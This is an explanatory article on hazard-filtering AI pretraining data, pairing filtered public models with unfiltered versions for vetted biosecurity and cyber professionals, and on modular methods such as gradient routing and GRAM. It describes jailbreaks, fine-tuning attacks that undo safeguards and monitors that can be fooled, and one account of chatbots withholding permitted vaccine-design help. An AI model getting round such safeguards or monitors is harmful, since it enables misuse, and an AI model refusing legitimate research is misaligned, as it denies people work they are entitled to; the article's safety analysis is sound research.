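# Hazard-filtered public AI models paired with unfiltered versions for vetted biosecurity and cybersecurity professionals

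## Why anyone would build two versions of a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know during pretraining, the first stage of training, when they process an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text contains what researchers call dual-use knowledge, which is useful for both protection and attack, such as how a virus spreads or how an intruder exploits a software flaw. Since 2024, several researchers have proposed that AI developers keep two versions of a model: one for the public that never learned the most dangerous material, and one that did for biologists and cyber defenders whose identity the developer has verified.

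One question in WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of AI models' risky biology knowledge, asks which mutations appeared consistently when the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air in a mammal experiment. A vaccine researcher could want the answer to judge which strains to prepare for, but someone hoping to make the virus spread better could want it too, and would word the question the same way. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, places such requests in a grey zone, where the harm depends on who is asking and why. A system that sees only the text can't tell these users apart. If it is strict, it turns away the vaccine researcher, but if it is lenient, an attacker can break a plainly harmful request into mundane questions and collect the answers one at a time.

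Safeguards do sometimes hinder legitimate research. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher working on a Lassa fever vaccine in Nigeria describes asking three chatbots for help with the design. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and held back. The Chinese model DeepSeek helped, and the researcher finished that stage of the design with it. This is one person's account, but any researcher who runs into such safeguards can take the request to a system with different rules.

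### Three places to put a restriction

A developer can intervene at three points. Before pretraining, it can remove text about dangerous subjects from the training data so that the model does not learn them. This is called hazard filtering, and the result is a filtered model. After pretraining, the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also add safeguard classifiers to the finished model, which are separate systems that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous.

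Refusals and classifiers leave hazardous knowledge in the model. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a determined attacker may still find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past its safeguards. Open-weight models are more vulnerable because anyone can download their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), leave out the classifiers and train the refusals away. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps of such training or fewer (each step a small update of the weights on a batch of text) had consistently undone the protections that earlier researchers built into open models.

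### What filtering does to a model

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to know whether the protection from filtering would last longer. They built a two-stage filter. First, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons, then searched the whole training collection for those terms. Any document with fewer than two of them stayed in. This search cleared about 92% of the documents with very little computation. The rest went to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell worrying material from ordinary biology. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the team's own language model.

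They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the strictest filtered model, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, over 8% of the pretraining collection. For a milder version, they used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens. The experiments therefore used the classifier, the more precise half of the filter, less than a description of the pipeline suggests. The team says it preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

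The filtering worked on its target. When the filtered models had to judge each answer to a WMDP-Bio question without seeing the other options, they did no better than chance. The team found no noticeable loss on general tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. But the biology questions in those tests covered high-school and college material, and the team left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the WMDP-Bio topics. A vaccine researcher can therefore infer very little about her own subject from the lack of side effects.

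The team then tested the models' tamper resistance, which is how much further training it takes to give a model a capability that its developer kept out. They trained the models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related papers over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best protections that developers add after pretraining. One of those protections, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the further training used harmless encyclopedia articles, which did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

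Withstanding 10,000 steps may not be enough. O'Brien and colleagues call it "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia processors, and somebody able to run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. The team puts more hope in the scarcity of good training material, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, but acknowledges that nobody knows how the effort of assembling a truly dangerous dataset relates to the damage it would do. The models were also small and weak by commercial standards.

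A second gap in filtering is that a model can still use material it never learned if someone supplies it in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put them to the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking blocked this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the right document can also read it without a model. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a long project in which the model connects many documents.

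### The lost-knowledge objection

The objection to filtering is that it also removes knowledge that defenders need. Scientists develop vaccines, tests and treatments from the same papers that explain how a virus passes between hosts, so no filter can remove only the harmful uses of a fact. Nor can anyone list in advance which facts will be needed in the next outbreak. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* makes the same point about practical skill. A model that does well on a test of laboratory troubleshooting developed with 57 virologists could help legitimate researchers and people pursuing harm equally well. A developer can quickly lift a refusal for a hospital laboratory, but it can't unlock knowledge that a filtered model never learned. The model may also answer without any sign that the knowledge is missing. When Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities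 with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of small models, some of the answers to health questions were fluent and completely false. Attackers can read the published literature, paste it into the prompt or use a model from a developer that does not filter, while most defenders use the mainstream products and ask openly.

One response is to accept the loss of good uses when the stakes are high enough. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* argues roughly that developers should prefer more targeted measures where those suffice, because removing a capability also blocks its good uses, but that removal can still be justified when the potential harms are severe.

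Another option is to filter less. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biology into three sets. The first and narrowest includes protocols for obtaining live high-risk pathogens, and the paper proposes excluding it from training data. The second covers dual-use methods such as general virus engineering, which legitimate scientists could get through access-controlled models. The third covers harmless biology and commonly known facts about risky topics, which a model should never refuse to discuss. If Marshall and colleagues are right that the catastrophic part is a tiny fraction of the field, the objection is much weaker, but it still has some force. The bird-flu question could plausibly fall into either of the first two sets, and they expect that some biosecurity specialists would need the first set too, after stricter vetting.

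The main reply to the objection is now that developers can filter the public model and keep an unfiltered one for users who pass a check. They already assume this arrangement in their middle set.

### How the two-version proposal developed

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, published in January 2024, is the earliest statement of the idea that later papers cite. In it, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research (2024) asked what a company could do if its models stayed as easy to jailbreak as they were then. For biology, the company would first remove the relevant training text, especially text on synthetic biology and virology, and check that the resulting model was weak in the subject. If no customer needed help with biology, it could stop there. Otherwise it would train a copy of the filtered model on the removed text and offer that copy through a separate access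 point. Customers would submit something like a passport and pay perhaps five times the normal price. Automated monitors would score the exchanges, and people would read the most suspicious ones. A user caught planning an attack would lose the account and be contacted by the FBI.

The plan is attractive because it can work even with poor monitors. Suppose a weapons project takes 100 questions and the monitors have just a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching the user at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If ten good answers were enough, the same monitors would catch the user only about 40% of the time, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that the case for the plan might depend on whether a model can help through a few excellent answers. The calculation also assumes that the monitors' chance of catching each question is independent, but a trick that fools them once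 may well fool them again.

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* does not propose the two-model split for hacking. Its reasoning is that the main model would probably be capable of cybercrime whatever the developer did, so for that risk it relies on monitoring, audits and bans on the main model, with identity checks where the company could manage them. The post also does not claim to help with open-weight models. In the comments on the LessWrong copy, someone who worked on bioweapon-risk evaluations called open models "the hard part" and guessed that an attacker could restore the missing knowledge with less than 5% of the original training computation. *Deep Ignorance* later tested that kind of attack, but with only about 0.06% as many tokens as the models' original training, which does not settle whether the guess is right.

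In May 2025, Wybitul proposed that people with verified credentials should get answers that others do not. He considered separate models the most straightforward way to do this. He liked their robustness, since an attacker cannot extract knowledge that a model does not contain, but rejected them as impractical because a company might have to train and maintain dozens. Two versions are far fewer, but the number grows quickly if a virologist should get virology without hacking and a security engineer the reverse. Four subjects that a developer can switch on or off separately make 16 combinations.

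A footnote in *Deep Ignorance*, published three months later, describes a cheaper variant. Filtered models can use text in their prompts, so a company could keep a single filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use material only for trusted users.

In January 2026, Rathi and Radford cited both earlier pieces and explicitly proposed the pair for closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. The general public would get a filtered version, and a fully capable one would be available by "trusted release". They call filtering a blunt instrument that is hard to get right for dual-use information, but they think it is safer than the alternatives as long as refusals and classifiers keep failing. They also expect that a developer could make the capable version by training the filtered one on the removed material, rather than starting from scratch. In *Modular Pretraining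 Enables Access Control* (July 2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues called separately trained models for different users a "gold standard" but said they were too expensive to train and deploy.

### Unfiltered and less restricted

A developer can serve professionals more easily by training one model on everything and relaxing the refusals or classifiers for accounts it has checked. This approach is easy to mistake for the one above, but the less-restricted version has the same knowledge as the public one, or nearly the same, and differs in what it will say or is allowed to say.

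Suppose an attacker with an ordinary account finds a jailbreak and asks the bird-flu question. If the vetted virologists use the same model as the public with fewer restrictions, the public model also contains the answer, and the jailbreak extracts it. If the virologists have an unfiltered model and the public has a filtered one, the public model never learned the answer, so the attacker has to supply the material himself. The same is true of someone who steals the public model's weights.

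A developer can combine the two kinds of restriction. In Greenblatt and Shlegeris's plan, the unfiltered copy still refuses questions about bioterrorism, even from a customer who has provided a passport. In practice, though, companies have relied on classifiers and refusal training, which Anthropic described in July 2026 as the current way to limit access to dual-use capabilities.

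## Training a filtered model and an unfiltered one

A developer can produce such a pair in three ways. It can train two models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. It can train a filtered model, then continue training a copy on the removed text. Or it can train only the filtered model and let approved users connect it to a library of the removed documents.

### Two full training runs

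Training the two models separately is the most expensive approach, but it needs the least new technique. The developer filters its text once, then trains one model on the whole collection and another on the text that passed the filter. O'Brien and colleagues did this in their experiments, using the same design and number of training tokens for both kinds of model. They repeated a little of the remaining text to make up for what the filter had removed. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, which is little compared with the training itself, so the pair costs roughly twice as much as a single model.

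How much the filtered model lacks depends on how finely the developer filters the training data. Rathi and Radford studied this with medicine as a stand-in for a hazard, because they couldn't afford models large enough to show a dangerous skill. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, the closest field, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Document filtering drops a whole article when a classifier judges it medical. Token filtering picks out the medical words and phrases and leaves the rest of the article. The stricter version, token removal, replaces each medical token with a blank marker. In the milder version, the model still reads the medical tokens but never trains on predicting them.

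Removing parts of documents rather than whole ones makes sense because medical information is scattered. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and about half the tokens in the documents flagged as medical were not medical. Dropping whole documents therefore loses a lot of ordinary text and still leaves many medical sentences in the data.

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. They measure a filtered model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) on medical papers, then estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the filtered model's training computation divided by that estimate. For the models with 1.8 billion weights, it was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

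The ratio of 7,000 is uncertain. For models trained this way, computation grows roughly with the square of model size, so the range from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights spans a factor of about 900 in computation. Unless the team also trained smaller unfiltered models for comparison, the 7,000 comes from extending a fitted line beyond the data. The direction of the trend looks reliable, though, because the slowdown grew with model size under both methods, and Roland and colleagues found the same widening gap in models of up to 5 billion weights.

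On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. When the team asked how adults usually get botulism, one of the token-filtered models listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated both kinds of filtering on models of up to about 1 billion weights and measured the effects more precisely, using the probability a model gave to the correct answer. At the largest size, the error on high-school and college biology questions rose about a third as much as the error on medical ones, whichever kind of filtering was used. That is a real disadvantage for a biologist who never applies for vetted access because her work doesn't seem sensitive.

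Filters also make mistakes, and a developer has to choose between missing more of the target material and removing more unrelated material. Glarou and Jaggi set their document filter to catch 99% of the medical documents in a test sample, and more than half of what it removed wasn't medical. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. They also warn that a sufficiently large model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. None of these teams trained a model with more than 6.9 billion weights, so nobody outside the AI companies knows how filtering errors affect the models people use.

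Each further capability profile (the set of subjects a version can handle) takes another full run.

### Branching from a filtered model

Branching, which Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed for biology, avoids a second full training run. The developer copies the filtered model and trains the copy further on virology, mixing in ordinary text so that it keeps its other skills. The resulting specialist model shares most of its training with the public one.

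An invented case gives a sense of the saving. Suppose the removed data make up 1% of the corpus and the developer mixes each removed token with nine ordinary ones. One pass over the removed data then takes 10% as many tokens as the original run and costs about 10% as much. A second full run costs 100%. More generally, the extra cost as a share of the original run is

r × (1 + m) × p

where r is the share of the corpus that the filter removed, m is the number of ordinary tokens per removed token, and p is the number of passes. Three passes in the example would cost 30%.

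The result depends heavily on r. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues used specialised text amounting to 1% of their general text, but it covered four subjects with only about 40 million tokens each. The strictest filter in O'Brien and colleagues' work removed over 8% of the documents. If those documents were of average length, one pass with the same nine-to-one mixture would take about 84% of the compute of a full run, eliminating most of the saving. Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of their tokens, so one pass with that mixture would take as much compute as two full runs.

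Branching takes little extra training if the filter is narrow, as Marshall and colleagues want it to be for biology, or if the developer trains the unfiltered version on only part of the removed text. Restoring only part of the text can leave out relevant material, however. The most strongly medical quarter of the text that Glarou and Jaggi removed consisted almost entirely of medical documents, but it held only about half of the medical documents in the corpus.

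### Putting the knowledge back

Rathi and Radford claim that a developer could teach the removed material back fairly efficiently, while an adversary would still find it expensive. They cite an appendix experiment in which they trained models of up to 521 million parameters on unfiltered text and switched the filter on at different points in the run. Waiting until 40% of the run had passed made filtering roughly ten times less effective. The experiment did not test teaching the removed material back to a filtered model.

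A developer that branches both models from one training run therefore has to start with filtered text and add the hazardous material later, for the unfiltered version. If it filtered only the last part of training for the public version, that model would keep much of the hazardous material it had learned early on.

Adding the missing knowledge later may or may not take much training. If a modest amount of medical text teaches a model most of what it will ever learn about medicine, the developer can restore the knowledge with little training, but so can an attacker with a modest collection of papers. If early training instead has a special influence on what a model becomes good at, even the developer might end up with a specialist model that is worse than one trained on everything from the start. The appendix is compatible with both explanations, and neither gives the developer an advantage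 over the attacker.

The more relevant test is a simulated attack in which the filtered models were trained on medical papers until their loss matched the unfiltered model's. Models filtered by token removal needed about 13 times as much of this training as models with a protection added after pretraining, but models filtered by document needed only 1.5 times as much. Larger models needed less of it in proportion to their original training.

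Glarou and Jaggi ran a similar attack, which needed little data in absolute terms. At 1 billion weights, the document-filtered model caught up after training on about 100,000 tokens from PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, and the token-filtered model after about 230,000. The original training run used about 20 billion tokens. At their settings, 100,000 tokens is two or three updates of the weights, so by this measure almost anyone could restore the knowledge.

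The measure is misleading, however, because a model can learn to predict medical papers without learning much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also tested their models on medical questions when the loss on papers matched. In the document-filtered model with 521 million weights, the error on those questions had risen slightly, from 1.37 to 1.54 above the unfiltered model's. The model had apparently learned how medical papers are written but little of what they report. *Deep Ignorance* is consistent with this, since its filtered models still hadn't caught up with the unfiltered one by the end of the attack.

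That result should discourage a developer as much as an attacker, because both would use the same basic procedure. But the developer has far more data. If the documents were again of average length, the strictest filter in that work removed about 42 billion tokens, more than a hundred times what the simulated attacker had. A developer also has the computing power to train on all of it, mixed with as much ordinary text as it likes. Rathi and Radford are therefore probably right that restoring the knowledge is harder for an adversary, but their appendix doesn't measure the advantage of having either the removed text or the computing power. The gap would shrink if the removed text leaked. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish theirs, as a precaution.

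Roland and colleagues came closer to testing branching directly. They trained a model of 800 million weights on general text, then trained separate copies on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or a rare programming language. A version of this method that trains only small add-on adapters did about as well as training a separate model for each subject. This is encouraging, but the comparison again uses the loss on text, which can recover well before a model can answer questions.

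### When the public model resists too well

Filtering can leave a model easy to retrain, at least by the loss measure. Glarou and Jaggi designed a method called DETER to make retraining harder. The developer first filters out medical documents. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, the developer takes one step in the opposite direction, adjusting the weights so that the model predicts the most medical of those documents worse. This adds about 2% to the computation and roughly a third to a half to the memory needed.

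At 1 billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million PubMed tokens to match the unfiltered model's loss, more than 20 times the 0.10 million needed after document filtering alone. The advantage was only about threefold in the smallest models, which had 113 million weights, and it grew with each increase in size. Performance on biology suffered slightly more than with document filtering and clearly less than with token filtering.

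The protection is still weak in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's training data, and Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small. They tested only medicine and trained each model only once.

A developer that branches from a public model like this has to undo resistance it deliberately built in. Judged by the loss on papers, this takes two million tokens, a negligible expense for an AI company. But when the suppressed model with 521 million weights had caught up on medical papers, its error on medical questions was still 2.32 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.54 above it for the model that had only gone through document filtering. The retraining had also made the suppressed model worse at biology and general subjects. At 1 billion weights, the team continued the retraining attack to 16 million tokens, and the suppressed model still ended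 behind the document-filtered one on medical questions.

Over the range tested, the more resistant model is a worse starting point for a specialist model. But the attack used only medical papers. A developer would mix in ordinary text, which would probably limit the damage to other subjects, and would train for far longer. It is not known whether the gap closes after billions of tokens.

A developer might avoid the problem by copying the model before suppression starts. In some of Glarou and Jaggi's runs, suppression began after 60% of the training, so a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from just before that point is an ordinary filtered model. The developer could continue training one copy with suppression for the public and another with the removed text mixed in for specialists. The specialist copy would also learn faster than a finished model, because developers make the updates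 smaller as training proceeds. On Glarou and Jaggi's schedule, the updates are still nearly half their maximum size at 60% of the training, compared with a tenth at the end.

They did not build a specialist model this way, so the idea is untested, and it loses much of the saving. In the example with 1% of the data removed, the specialist copy needs the remaining 40% of the ordinary run plus the removed text, or about 41% of a full run instead of 10%. Starting suppression late also affects the public model. At 521 million weights, it made the model 16 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, compared with 13.5 times for suppression from the beginning, but it also did more damage to the model's ability in biology.

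### A filtered model with a library

A developer can also keep the filtered model's weights unchanged and give it a dual-use library that only trusted users can search, as in the *Deep Ignorance* footnote. No copy of the model has learned the material, so this differs from both an unfiltered model and a less-restricted version of a model trained on it.

Giving the model the relevant pages with each request requires no extra training, and the developer can add a new paper the day it comes out. However, each request costs more to run because the model has to process those pages again.

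The evidence that this would satisfy a specialist is weak. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well when the team supplied an abstract with each question, but the team had instructed a language model to write questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can find a stated answer in a paragraph. A virologist designing a vaccine has to combine dozens of papers, notice where they disagree, and know which laboratory details they omit. Rathi and Radford report that their filtered models could repeat medical terms from a question but almost always used them wrongly. Those were small models working without documents, and a larger one might do much better, but it would also need enough knowledge of the field to search for the right paper.

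Circuit breaking, another safeguard, would presumably block text from the approved library just as it blocks biothreat text that someone pastes into a prompt. A developer that wanted circuit breaking in the public model would have to give approved users a copy without it, and would again be maintaining two versions.

The library may make monitoring easier. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model without the background knowledge would have to reason at length about a hazardous task, which would give safeguard classifiers much more reasoning to examine.

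### The cost of keeping two versions

Branching makes pretraining cheaper but does not reduce the work that follows. The developer still has to post-train both versions, teaching each to follow some instructions and refuse others, and test both for safety. It has to repeat this work whenever it updates the pair.

A developer can't assume that the same post-training will work on both models. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model had trouble telling the two kinds apart and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Token-filtered models were also poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to teach a public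 model to refuse questions about one part of a filtered subject and attempt those about another.

Both models are also hard to test. The developer has to show that the public model lacks the hazardous knowledge, but multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option would score 46% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%. They had to discard the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. The developer also has to show that the specialist model has regained the knowledge. If the developer branched to save money, it has no fully unfiltered model of the same size to compare with.

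The table extends the earlier example, with 1% of the data removed and one pass over that 1%. It assumes, using an invented figure, that post-training and testing each version costs 20% of a full pretraining run. It leaves out the 2% for suppression.

| Arrangement | Pretraining | Post-training and testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 100% | 20% | 120% |
| Two full runs | 200% | 40% | 240% |
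| Branch from the finished filtered model | 110% | 40% | 150% |
| Split after 60% of the run | 141% | 40% | 181% |
| Filtered model with a library | 100% | 20%, plus tests of the library | 120% or more |

On these numbers, a branched pair costs 25% more than a single model. If post-training and testing cost as much as pretraining, the pair would cost 55% more, because branching saves nothing on those two steps.

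Roland and colleagues point out that separate deployments are inefficient when some of the models get little use, which is likely for a version that only vetted virologists can access. This inefficiency is one reason for interest in models with removable parts. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) lists the ability to produce two models, one with the dual-use capability and one without, as an advantage of that approach over filtering. Branching can also produce both models, but it requires further training and a second full set of weights to run.

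No frontier AI company appears to have announced such a pair, though one could have trained an unfiltered counterpart for internal use without telling anyone. When O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, several companies had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* are a public matched pair, but the team built them for research, never trained them to work as chatbots, and released both for anyone to download.

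## Building one model with removable knowledge

A developer could replace the two models with one whose hazardous knowledge sits in a part the developer can switch off. Only vetted users would have that part switched on. Ordinary training makes this difficult because any text can change any weight, so what the model learns about virology gets mixed with everything else.

### Gradient routing

During training, backpropagation calculates how each weight should change to reduce the model's prediction error. These proposed changes are called gradients. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposes blocking some gradients depending on the text, so that a passage about virology, for example, would change only a chosen group of weights. The developer deletes that group after training.

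Labels are never complete, so a developer who removes the labelled virology text instead of routing it will leave some virology in the training data. Cloud and colleagues found that routing makes up for some of the missing labels. They trained a model with 303 million weights and routed a single token, "California", to one of the numbers that the model passes between its layers. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this effect absorption. Once the chosen weights have learned something about a subject, they also help with unlabelled text on that subject, so training has fewer errors to correct elsewhere in the model.

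They also tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million weights by routing 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen weights damaged the whole model. Its loss rose by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on papers about risky biology. Briefly retraining the model on web text repaired most of the damage. After this retraining and a small simulated attack using two of the papers, the loss was still 0.18 higher on risky biology but only 0.03 higher on web text.

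In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced the damage by training the model to work without the removable weights. Clearly hazardous text updates only those weights. They are switched off for some of the clearly safe text, so the model can't come to depend on them. All other text trains the whole model as usual. The team used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. The model lost as much general knowledge as if it had been trained with about 5% less computation. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to undo the removal, as many as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. An attacker needed only 13 million to undo RMU, a method that tries to make a finished model unlearn a subject.

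Some knowledge still escapes into the rest of the model. To measure how much, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, using Spanish as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the removable weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read about 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the number left unlabelled. The share that escaped fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though all of these models are tiny.

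They point out that the developer can keep the version from before the deletion for trusted users and release the one from after it.

### How GRAM works

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, is the method that Roland and colleagues developed to do this for several subjects at once. They start from a transformer, the standard design for language models. Each of its layers contains a feed-forward block, which processes the model's internal representation of each token. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a much smaller module beside it for each hazardous subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever blocks are on:

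h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off, and m₁ is always 1. The developer sets the switches for each batch of training text and later for each user.

For each batch of ordinary text, GRAM keeps the core on and updates it along with the other shared weights. In a fraction of these batches, it also turns on and updates one randomly chosen module. Otherwise the modules would never be trained on ordinary text, and turning one on would make the model worse at everyday tasks.

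For a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module are on and the other modules are off. Training always updates the virology module, but it updates the shared weights only some of the time, with probability one half in the main experiment.

A GRAM model's shared weights have trained on some of the hazardous text, so the model is not strictly filtered even with its modules off. The removal presumably works because the virology module was on whenever the shared weights trained on that text and supplied much of the subject knowledge. Switching the module off removes its contribution from every layer.

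### The compute ratio

To compare versions of a model, Roland and colleagues use a measure they call the compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the text and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. For any other version, they work out how many training steps the ordinary model needed to reach the same loss, then divide by the number for the finished ordinary model. For a version M and a dataset D,

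CR(M, D) = L_D⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) / L_D⁻¹(ℓ(B, D))

where ℓ is the loss, B is the ordinary model, and L_D⁻¹ converts a loss on D into a number of training steps. A ratio of 1 on virology papers means that the version predicts them as well as the ordinary model does. A ratio of 0.5 means that it does only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. If both models had the same training computation, this is the inverse of Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown, so their slowdown of 30 is a ratio of about 0.03.

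The conversion uses the curve L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where L(s) is the loss after s training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants fitted for each dataset. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss can make a large difference in the ratio. If α were 0.1 (an invented figure) and s₀ were negligible, a ratio of 0.60 would correspond to a loss about 5% higher than the ordinary model's.

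A lower ratio is better for a subject the developer wants to remove. In a test on children's stories, with four story topics standing in for hazards, the average ratio for removed topics was 0.69 when batches on those topics never updated the shared weights and 0.89 when they always did. But always updating the shared weights also raised the ratio for ordinary stories from 0.90 to 0.97, so a developer has to trade thorough removal against a better general model.

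### Four subjects in one model

The main experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of ordinary text, made up of educational web pages, computer code and general scientific papers. Another 160 million tokens covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each of these four subjects had its own module with 49.2 million weights. Roland and colleagues tested five capability profiles, one with every module off and four with a single module on.

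They compared GRAM with four alternatives:

- Filtering, with a separate training run for each profile.
- Low-rank adapters, or LoRA. The developer trains a model on ordinary text, freezes its weights, then trains a small set of additional weights for each subject. Vetted users get the model with the adapter attached.
- Full fine-tuning, which is branching with a complete copy of the model for each subject.
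- MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on the unwanted subjects as uncertain as possible.

GRAM and LoRA both performed close to the filtered models on ordinary text, the subjects they kept and the subjects they removed. Full fine-tuning did too, but it needs a separate model for each profile. Retraining the unlearned models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject restored most of the knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove.

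The results on the children's stories, from models with 26 million weights, show the same weakness in unlearning. All figures are compute ratios, and the last column gives the ratio after a small retraining attack.

| Method | Ordinary stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
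| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even filtering leaves a ratio of 0.78 here. A small model predicts stories about aliens, one of the removed topics, mostly by using ordinary English, which it can learn from any other story. The ratio therefore doesn't mean the model knows 78% as much about aliens. The figures are more useful for comparing methods than for judging how much dangerous knowledge remains.

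Roland and colleagues report that GRAM cuts training computation fivefold, because filtering needs five training runs for the five profiles and GRAM needs one. A developer that wanted only a public version and one professional version would save half. These savings are relative to separate full runs. LoRA and full fine-tuning used no more training computation than GRAM in this experiment, so a developer already willing to branch from a filtered model would save little training computation with GRAM. GRAM's advantage over full branching comes when the models are in use, since it needs only one copy of the core. The four modules together increase the number of stored weights by about a quarter.

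GRAM does better than LoRA when a user needs several subjects. With all four modules on, it was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all four on at once. LoRA got worse with all four adapters attached. If GRAM's result holds for every combination, one training run with four modules covers all 16 capability profiles. In the test on children's stories, GRAM with 20 modules still performed much worse on removed topics than on kept ones, although the gap was somewhat smaller than with four modules.

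A switch can also be set between 0 and 1. As Roland and colleagues turned up the virology module in the larger model, the model's performance on virology papers rose smoothly to about the ordinary level, while its performance on other text hardly changed. A developer could in principle offer partial access this way, but it couldn't tell from a lower loss on virology papers which facts or skills become available at each setting.

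### When half the labels are missing

All of these results come from tests in which the developer knew which text was hazardous. Roland and colleagues also ran a test with the labels removed from half the training data. With filtering and LoRA, the unlabelled half had to be treated as ordinary text, so the models learned from the virology papers in it. With GRAM, the model trained on that half with every module on, updating all the weights.

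With the modules switched off, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On ordinary text, its ratio was 0.96, slightly below filtering's 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute the better removal to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly.

This is probably the best argument for GRAM, because a developer sorting trillions of tokens will certainly miss some. But the experiment used a smaller model, with 400 million weights, and the team had to shrink each module from 10% to 1.25% of the usual feed-forward block to get good results. The team reported results only with every module off, so nobody knows whether such small modules would hold enough virology to be useful to a virologist.

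The missing labels were also easier to cope with than a real classifier's mistakes. The team split each portion of the data in half, so the unlabelled papers were presumably much like the labelled ones. A classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, such as a laboratory method in the middle of a forum discussion. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment is a more realistic test because it used labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, including its errors. At the same level of general ability, their model retained less biology than models trained on filtered text. This advantage is encouraging because it survived real labelling errors, although Wikipedia is much tidier than the web as a whole.

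### Scaling to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. Filtering, LoRA and GRAM all produced lower compute ratios on the removed subjects as the models grew, while performance on ordinary text and virology stayed high. Their explanation is that a larger model has already learned most of the general patterns of language, so more of its remaining improvement on nuclear physics papers has to come from learning nuclear physics.

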